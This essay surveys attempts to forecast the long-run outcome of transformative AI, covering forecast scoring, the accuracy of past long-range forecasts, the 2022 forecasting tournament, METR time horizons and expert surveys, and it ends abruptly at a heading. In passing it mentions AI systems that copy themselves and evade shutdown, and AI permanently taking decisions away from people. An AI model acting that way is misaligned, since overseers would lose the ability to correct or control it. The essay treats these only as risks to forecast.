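# Forecasting the Long-Run Impact of Transformative AI, and Whether Grand Historical Comparisons Help Decisions

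## What is being forecast, and what counts as a good or bad outcome

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Its long-run outcome is the state of the world decades or centuries after it arrives, rather than its first effects on jobs, prices or elections. Researchers, grant-makers and governments try to forecast that outcome by surveying experts, extending growth trends, comparing AI with earlier technologies and arguing from philosophy. People make decisions about AI now, but may not live to see the results that matter most. One such decision came on June 12, 2026, when the US government issued an export-control directive that cut off foreign nationals' access to two models built by the AI developer Anthropic. LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) mentions the directive alongside forecasts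 that run to 2100, though it is far from obvious how the directive bears on them. The paper reports results from a standing panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, adopted the term "transformative AI" in 2016, and most readers took it to mean something smaller than intended. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, partly blamed talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures across recorded history, including life expectancy, income per head and energy use per person. The chart shows a much larger change after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

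"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is still a loose standard. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that one can list advances that might qualify, such as systems that outperform people in a wide array of jobs, without it being clear what the comparison would mean for them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that forecasters often substitute something easier to measure, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. They also warn against confusing the date when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, with the date when people use it widely or when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that do most economically valuable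 work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

### Size, direction and the effect of an action

Forecasts about transformative AI address three questions that people often confuse: how large the impact will be, whether it will be good or bad, and which action would change it. *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018) has an example that helps separate them. Suppose an Englishman in 1780 wants to make industrialisation go well and can foresee exactly how much steam and factories will remake the world.

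The Englishman still does not know whether the change will be good or bad. An economic historian writing for LSE (2022) uses early industrial England to show that higher material living standards do not necessarily bring better health or shorter working hours. Most people in industrialised countries today are nonetheless prosperous and long-lived, and the University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* describes a dispute that economic historians have yet to settle. The answer therefore depends on which people and which period he considers. He also does not know what to do. Garfinkel found it unclear that anyone in 1780 could have done much with a lasting, foreseeable effect on the world today. The Englishman lacks leverage, which in Garfinkel's usage means finding something that could go either way and whose outcome will then last. This thought experiment shows that large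 changes can occur without leverage, but it covers only one country, so we cannot infer from it how often the two coincide.

Agriculture shows even more clearly that a large change is not necessarily a good one. The blog Cold Takes offers the guess that quality of life fell noticeably when farming began, around 10,000 BCE, as more people came to live under intense hierarchy and even slavery, and that it rose a great deal after the Industrial Revolution. The guess is tentative because data from before 1700 are thin. If it is right, the two events that define "transformative" had opposite effects on quality of life, so we could not tell whether AI would improve or worsen life just from knowing that it was transformative.

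Forecasters today can also agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about whether it will cause a catastrophe. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that both camps put the chance of AI outperforming humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 at about 90%, but their estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by then differed by a factor of more than 100. Agreeing about capability didn't quite mean agreeing about impact, because some of the sceptics thought that machines would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm.

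Lock-in is a state that is very hard to reverse. Muehlhauser suggests that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, long before most of it had happened. If AI follows that pattern, the chance to influence it could pass while its effects still look small. In 2018, Garfinkel doubted that truly irreversible decisions about AI would come soon, because there are few historical examples of lock-in that lasted for centuries, and fewer where people could have predicted which choice would turn out well.

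### Ways of grading an outcome

Forecasting whether an outcome will be good requires a standard for grading it. The simplest standard is whether humans go extinct. It is also the crudest, because every future with survivors gets the same grade, whether they flourish or live under a permanent tyranny.

Existential catastrophe is a broader term, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. *Extinction of the human species*, a review article, traces the idea to a 2013 definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which also includes irrecoverable collapse and some stranger dystopias. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats it as several outcomes, because extinction, irrecoverable collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human influence are different events that can't be measured on a single scale of damage.

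The phrase "could have achieved" is the difficult part. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses a version by the philosopher Toby Ord, which refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The simplest reading, that this potential is worth as much as the best future still open, seems wrong because an event that cut the chance of that future to one in a billion would destroy no potential. Ord instead treats potential as some function of all the open futures, and deliberately leaves the function unspecified. He also counts new kinds of moral agents that humans create as part of "humanity", so the end of the biological species might not be the end of humanity's potential.

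Forecasting questions need more precise definitions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that, for at least a million years starting before 2100, either world output stays below $1 trillion a year (about one percent of its 2022 level) or the population stays below one million. This definition is clear, although nobody will be able to check whether a collapse lasts a million years. It also excludes a good deal, including some outcomes that many people who worry about AI would call existential catastrophes. For example, AI systems could permanently take every important decision away from people while eight billion humans live comfortably and the economy grows.

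A death toll is easier to verify. LEAP asked whether AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. It also asked about a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Both thresholds can be checked within a human lifetime. But neither distinguishes between a disaster that permanently sets the world's course and one from which the world recovers in fifty years, and neither counts a loss of freedom or control that kills no one.

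Health and income are the measures that economic historians can reconstruct, at least roughly, over long periods, and they capture improvement as well as disaster. They can also move in different directions, as the English case shows, and someone then has to decide how many years of life a higher wage is worth. *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, which draws on the same six measures that Muehlhauser charted, notes that no long-run data exist for subjective well-being, social well-being or the worldwide rate of slavery. Charts of human progress should be read with some care when they omit slavery for lack of data.

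Reported life satisfaction better reflects how people experience their own lives. Rosenberg and colleagues' list of bad outcomes over the next thousand years included human well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend), accidents or misuse. The two camps' median forecasts for the whole list were 30% and 40%, much closer than their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, so the choice of standard and horizon made a large difference. But satisfaction surveys cover only people who are alive to answer. People may also grow used to conditions their grandparents would have refused, so a contented population could still have lost something of enormous value.

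The most demanding standard measures a future's value as a share of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, split the value of the future into two factors: Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing, the expected value of the future given survival. *Introducing Better Futures* describes a possible world that survives but is less than a tenth as good as it might have been. No other standard here would count such a world as a failure. However, the value of the best feasible future can't be observed. Two people who agree on every fact about the year 2500 could still grade it very differently because they disagree about ethics, and no amount of data would settle that disagreement.

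### Making and scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often an event has occurred among past cases they treat as similar to the one at hand. Those cases are called the reference class. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google. Hardly any of the perhaps millions of past start-ups became anything like Google, so her claim starts with a tiny probability, and it would take strong evidence to raise it.

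It is hard to choose a reference class for AI. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) sets out several candidates, with reasons for and against each. One compares AI with other possible causes of human extinction, though one can object that AI, unlike an asteroid, pursues goals. Another looks at governments and corporations, which are already more powerful than any individual, and asks what share of the world's resources they have come to control. These two classes measure different outcomes, extinction and control of resources, and the data give a forecaster no basis for preferring one class over another.

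The usual way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower is better. When scores are averaged over many questions, confident mistakes raise the average heavily. A person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time.

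Calibration, a related test, measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About nine in ten of a well-calibrated person's 90% forecasts come true, which gives an average score of 0.09 on those questions. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on short-range political and economic questions.

Brier scores and calibration checks need many resolved questions, but the long-run outcome of AI is a single unresolved one. Suppose one person gives catastrophe by 2100 a 1% chance and another gives it 20%. If the century passes safely, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.04, where lower is better, but the second person can reasonably reply that an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions may not be on long-term, vague ones.

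Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given course of action would change that chance. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an event if some other event or policy happens, is more helpful. In the 2023 study, the median "concerned" participant put the risk of catastrophe at 9% if governments enforced an international pause of at least six months in AI development by 2030, and at about 22% if they did not. Some of that gap may not be an effect of the pause itself, because a world whose governments agree to one is probably more cautious and cooperative in other ways too.

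A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecaster's view on a larger question, such as whether an independent evaluator will find by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves and evade shutdown. A robust choice does acceptably well across many possible futures, though it may not be the best choice in any of them. It appeals to people who doubt that the cruxes will be resolved in time.

### Three uses of history

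A historical framing, such as "a second industrial revolution" or "a turning point", describes the present by its place in history. Such framings can rest on quite different kinds of reasoning, all of which appear in Karnofsky's essay.

One approach is to extend a long trend. World economic growth has mostly accelerated over the millennia, and Karnofsky cites a model that extends this acceleration to explosive growth around the middle of this century. Such projections often involve hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. No real economy can do that, so the trend must break at some point. People therefore disagree about whether the forces behind the trend still operate, and for how long they will.

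A historical analogy is an inference from one or a few named past cases to the present one, and it is only as good as the resemblance between them. To answer the complaint that enthusiasts have overhyped AI before, Karnofsky goes back to see what those enthusiasts predicted. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, draws a lesson from general-purpose technologies (those, like electricity, that spread into most of the economy): they typically transform societies, but very gradually. He also argues that if AI replaces human labour in most domains, the closest precedents are the Neolithic Revolution, when farming began, and the Industrial Revolution. The analogies with electricity and with the birth of farming lead to rather different expectations, and choosing between them requires a forecast of whether AI will replace most human labour, which neither analogy can provide.

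A third claim is that the present is a unique turning point. Karnofsky's "most important century" is the best-known version. This claim is in tension with the other two, because the more unusual the present is, the less any past case resembles it and the weaker the reasons for expecting an old trend to continue. People who make the claim also tend to assume, without saying so, that action now can change the outcome. Karnofsky observes that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined. The size of that growth is a good reason to think our era is unusual, but it takes a separate argument to show that a particular law or grant this decade would change how things turn out.

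## How accurate past long-range forecasts have been

People tend to argue for or against long-range forecasting by citing selected successes or failures. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) instead looked for large collections of forecasts that covered ten years or more and that someone had later checked for accuracy. Muehlhauser found a few studies of such forecasts and commissioned another, but had difficulty learning much of value from any of them.

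### Scoring the futurists of the 1960s

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how often a forecast had to be right. Another from the same year was that automation would reach "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Precise forecasts can also be hard to score. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers who tried to check this found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which covered only people aged 15 and over.

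Even when we know how many of someone's forecasts came true, their record is hard to judge, because old forecasters seldom stated probabilities. If half came true, that is a good record for someone who gave each forecast a 50% chance but a terrible one for someone who gave each 90%. A fair test also needs a baseline for the same questions, such as a poll of educated people or a straight-line extension of the trend, because anyone can get a good record by making easy predictions, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Muehlhauser rarely found such a baseline. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises ever went back to check them.

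Muehlhauser (2017) examined one of the most famous works of professional futurism, *The Year 2000*, which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts rate each item on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" down to "What were they thinking?", and counted an item as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay". About 45 of the 100 met that standard. The best-rated items included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

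Whether 45 out of 100 is a poor result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates, but they might have meant only that most of the items had a good chance. Muehlhauser resolves this ambiguity using a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities on which the two would have bet at odds between five to one against and five to one on. Those odds correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have put the first hundred above 83%. Giving all hundred items a 90% chance when 45 came true would result in a Brier score of 0.45, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, but without a 1967 poll of other experts on the same list, we can't say whether their contemporaries would have done better.

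Almost every item on the list is about whether a technology would arrive. A reader in 1967 who knew all 100 outcomes would have learned that businesses would use computers widely, but very little about whether people in 2000 would be better off as a result.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

Muehlhauser thought that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these faults, but in 2019 nobody had yet published results for its 25-year forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues have since scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Tetlock had collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. In both years he asked how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test explosion. In 1997 he also asked how likely each of 40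 border changes and secessions was.

He picked subjects that change slowly so that the forecasters had a reasonable chance of being right, but he left out countries such as Iceland, where change was so unlikely that including them would have made the test too easy. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them proliferation experts. Of the 34 who took part in 1997, eleven counted as proliferation experts and nine as border experts. People counted as experts if they said they had worked or published on the subject.

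The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" columns show the score someone would have received by assigning every case the true frequency of change for that horizon as its probability, a frequency nobody could have known in advance.

| Horizon | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: experts | Borders: base rate | Borders: non-experts | Borders: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
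| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all horizons, the proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. The experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years, against 52% from non-experts, and 9% to those that did not, against 13%, so their lead did not come just from predicting fewer bombs. Expertise made no detectable difference on borders, where the experts averaged 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092.

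Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the principles behind building a nuclear bomb are better understood than the causes of secession. In 1997, one forecaster worried most about South Asia and North Korea, and estimated that North Korea was five to ten years from a bomb. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Forecasting the long-run outcome of AI seems closer to forecasting border changes, or harder, because nobody has watched earlier societies go through the same process and recorded the steps.

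These results are limited evidence because the samples are tiny and participants spent only about a minute on each country. Participants had to answer in steps of 0.1, rounding any probability closer to zero than to 0.1 down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. This scale can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% risk, and much of the argument about human extinction is over risks in that range. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, account for every nuclear "yes". The significance tests treat 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases, although many concern the same country, so the evidence for an expert advantage is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. The paper acknowledges most of these limitations and says that whatever predictability it found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

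Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to how forecast error grew over time and extrapolated it. On the extrapolated curve, border forecasts become no better after about 50 years than answering 50% to every question, while proliferation experts' forecasts are still better than that at 100 years.

That projection deserves little weight, because the curve is based on only three points in time and always answering 50% is a very low standard for rare events. Someone who predicted no nuclear changes at all would have scored 0.12 at 25 years, far better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

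Long-range forecasts also require people to combine yearly risks correctly. If an event has a constant yearly probability *f*, and the years are independent, its probability over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war therefore becomes 63.4% over a century, whereas adding the yearly chances would give 100% and averaging them would give 1%. The forecasters' answers were closer to the correct formula than to simple addition, but most of those who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more increased their estimates too slowly over longer periods. Estimates of AI catastrophe "by 2100" cover a similar period and may contain the same error.

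The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Proliferation experts gave 5% and non-experts 13%. No one used one, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73 (lower is better). Whoever gives a disaster the lowest probability will look like the best forecaster until it happens. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend logarithmic scoring for extreme risks. When an event happens, this score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave it, so a 10% forecast scores 2.3 and a 1% forecast scores 4.6, whereas their Brier scores (0.81 and 0.98) are fairly close together.

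### People who thought they lived in a transformational period

One item in the 1997 questionnaire bears directly on historical framings. Participants had to place themselves on a nine-point scale. At one end was the view that the world was in a "transformational period" in which the old rule that the strong do as they like was becoming irrelevant. At the other was the view that calculations of power would continue to dominate world politics.

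Tetlock and colleagues had predicted that people who held the first view would see nuclear weapons as less useful. To their surprise, people who doubted the transformation saw less risk of nuclear war. The correlations were −0.37 for the next 10 years, −0.43 for 25, −0.47 for 50 and −0.41 for 100. These are moderate, based on 34 people, and don't show that the view of history caused the forecasts, since a general sense that the world is unstable could produce both.

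Since no nuclear war occurred, the believers' higher estimates should have made their forecasts somewhat less accurate, though 25 years without a nuclear war can't prove them wrong. But the paper links accurate forecasts of nuclear war to confidence in deterrence, a belief that the Cold War had few close calls, and expertise in proliferation, and reports no link with the view of history. Experts and non-experts in proliferation also gave nearly the same average answer to the item (5.8 and 5.6), so a different reading of the era probably doesn't explain the experts' better scores. The responses are some evidence that people with a sweeping view of history forecast differently, but not that they forecast more accurately.

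### Economic models over 10 and 25 years

Statistical models can forecast respectably over the same horizons. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) tested six models on long annual records of ten economic variables from several countries. For variables that tend to return to a normal level, a very simple model was reasonably well calibrated at both 10 and 25 years. It predicts each year's value from the previous year's, with a drift back towards the average. A random walk, which starts from today's value and has uncertainty that grows over time, was also reasonably well calibrated at both horizons for variables that don't return to a normal level.

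This is encouraging about calibration, but a calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless. If a model's range for 25 years ahead runs from stagnation to a boom, the outcome may well fall inside it, but the range will be of little use to a finance minister. The models are also estimated from past data, so their success at forecasting ordinary decades is weak evidence about how they would perform in a decade when transformative AI arrives. Lunsford and West didn't test human judgment, so their result doesn't show whether to trust a person who departs from the model.

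### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest attempt so far to collect long-range forecasts that can be scored later. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on relevant subjects. They forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other sources, and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. They also tried to persuade one another and were paid if they succeeded.

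According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially moved the other's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so the disagreement probably wasn't only about AI.

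These medians warrant caution. According to figures that readers of the announcement quoted from the full report, 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take such risks seriously. The form of the question can also matter a great deal. In a separate survey of the public, asking for extinction risks as odds instead of percentages lowered the answers by a factor of a million. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute guessed that the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants.

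By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions concerned scores on standard tests of language models, namely MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% respectively, and superforecasters 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Both groups had given even lower probabilities, 8.6% and 2.3%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Across these four questions, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

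The four misses in the same direction are not independent evidence. The tests all reward similar abilities, two of them in mathematics, and a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could produce all four. The forecasters were also too optimistic about some other technologies. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. So we can't fix the next set of forecasts by assuming that technology always arrives sooner than people think.

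Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two crude rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still showed no advantage over extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules would be much less accurate in a period when the trend broke.

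Participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The organisers had hoped it would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but for now a good record on two- or three-year questions is no reason to prefer one person's 1% chance of extinction to another's 6%. The low correlations may partly reflect noise, since 38 questions, several of them closely related, measure skill only roughly, which can hide real correlations. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

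### Recent AI forecasts and what happened

Later forecasts have had the same trouble with speed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first paper from the standing panel known as LEAP, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 60% chance, a quarter gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

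The forecast event came about a year later. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found working with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and confirmed the result the next day, as Innovation Insights also reported in *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026). The event may have come earlier, since according to Williams, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September.

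A 60% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.16, which is respectable. The experts who said 30% would score 0.49. But these scores don't account for timing. By the compounding formula above, a 60% chance spread evenly over the fifteen years to 2040 is about 6% a year. Most experts presumably thought the later years were likelier, since they expected AI to keep improving, so their implied chance for the first year was probably even lower. One early arrival could be luck, but since this one came after the olympiad result, it looks more like a repeat of the same underestimate.

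The other comparison uses a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which is described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people first do a set of timed tasks, mostly in software. METR then runs an AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve relating its success rate to the time people needed, and uses the curve to estimate the task length at which the system would succeed 50% or 80% of the time. An 80% horizon of three hours means that the system should succeed at 80% of the tasks that take an expert three hours. It doesn't mean that the system works for three hours unaided, or that it could do any three-hour office task.

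In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This exceeded the public's median with more than seven months left in the year and was within half an hour of the other two.

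METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on November 20 and added evidence on abilities that matter for AI research. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the new horizon at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. That figure comes from an enlarged set of tasks, and Faisal does not say which success rate it refers to, so it is not directly comparable with the median expert forecast of 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of the year. As a rough check, if the 80% horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from its level in early May, it would have passed ten hours by November, about three times that forecast.

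A doubling on this scale need not mean the same amount of progress each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 2026 forecasts fall in the second range, where longer tasks are harder for AI, so this finding doesn't account for the forecasters' error.

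Some forecasts have instead overestimated progress, at least on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from a general index of model capability were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, were more than 110 times as long as either company's. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a similar gap in the November update. METR had models design new evaluations of AI, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people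 at grading philosophical arguments.

Whether forecasters were too cautious depends on what they were forecasting. They clearly underestimated how soon AI would do well on problems with checkable answers. There is less evidence on open-ended work, but the most aggressive projections there seem to have predicted much faster progress than occurred.

### Faster progress and good outcomes

All the AI surprises above concern what systems can do. A forecaster who gave AI a 2% chance of winning gold at the olympiad underestimated its mathematical ability, but we can't infer from that whether she is too optimistic or too pessimistic about 2100.

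The mistake should change some people's estimates of risk. Anyone who thought catastrophe was unlikely because powerful AI was many decades away now has less reason to think so, and should raise their estimate unless other reasons justify keeping it low. People who already expected powerful AI but thought humans would keep it under control have much less to revise. The sceptics in the 2023 study, for instance, already expected AI to outperform people by 2100.

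People who expect fast progress aren't necessarily pessimistic either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AI to complete 8-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the public expected this by 2037. Yet 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

Speed does matter for preparation. If the median expert expects a capability in fifteen years and it arrives in one, safety tests, laws and plans to share the gains that were designed for the later date will come too late. That is a reason to start sooner on measures that would help in any case, but a government would still have to work out which measures those are. The hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts also give reason not to assume that the benefits will arrive as quickly as the capabilities, since even if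 a model could design a better electrolyser in an afternoon, someone would still have to build the plant.

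## What surveys of experts and forecasters predict

Most of the numbers people quote about AI's long-run outcome come from surveys. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, and in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about 2100. So we have to judge a survey by who answered it, exactly what they were asked, and whether the answers are consistent with each other.

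### Five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad

Surveys often ask experts to divide 100% among several possible outcomes. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts a question of this kind in 2012 and 2013, and later surveys have kept roughly the same format. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that included such a question. Its 2,778 participants had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before.

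The respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then gave a probability to each of five kinds of overall impact on humanity "in the long run": "extremely good" (for example, rapidly growing human flourishing), mildly good, roughly neutral, mildly bad, and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a 2019 survey that used the same five outcomes. The median answers in the table don't add up to 100% because each median was calculated separately.

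| Long-run impact | 2019, all respondents | 2023, academia | 2023, industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 12.75% |
| On balance good | 27% | 25% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 2% | 5% | 5% |

In the journal version of the 2023 study, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both 2022 and 2023. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three years.

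Most of the researchers surveyed thought AI could plausibly turn out either well or badly. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

In January 2024, newspapers reduced the survey results to a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes. The 5% was the median answer, while the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The question gave no time frame, asked respondents to assume that the AI in question would exist, and mentioned extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

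About 18,500 researchers had working email addresses, and 15% of them responded. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk, offered everyone $50, and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. These steps help, but they can't rule out that worried researchers were more willing to answer than unworried ones with the same job and background. In the most extreme case, where everyone who didn't respond would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, the true share giving it at least 10% would be about 6%, not 38%. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the 38% figure depends on nonrespondents having similar views to respondents.

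The 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues gives inconsistent figures for people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. It reports that 71% of them gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little. Elsewhere it gives the first group's median answer as 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. On a separate question about extinction, the two groups differed less, with medians of 9% and 5%. Even that difference may only mean that worried people spend more time thinking about the subject.

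AI Impacts, the research project behind these surveys, has since published another round, carried out in 2024. It is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### The size of the impact by 2040

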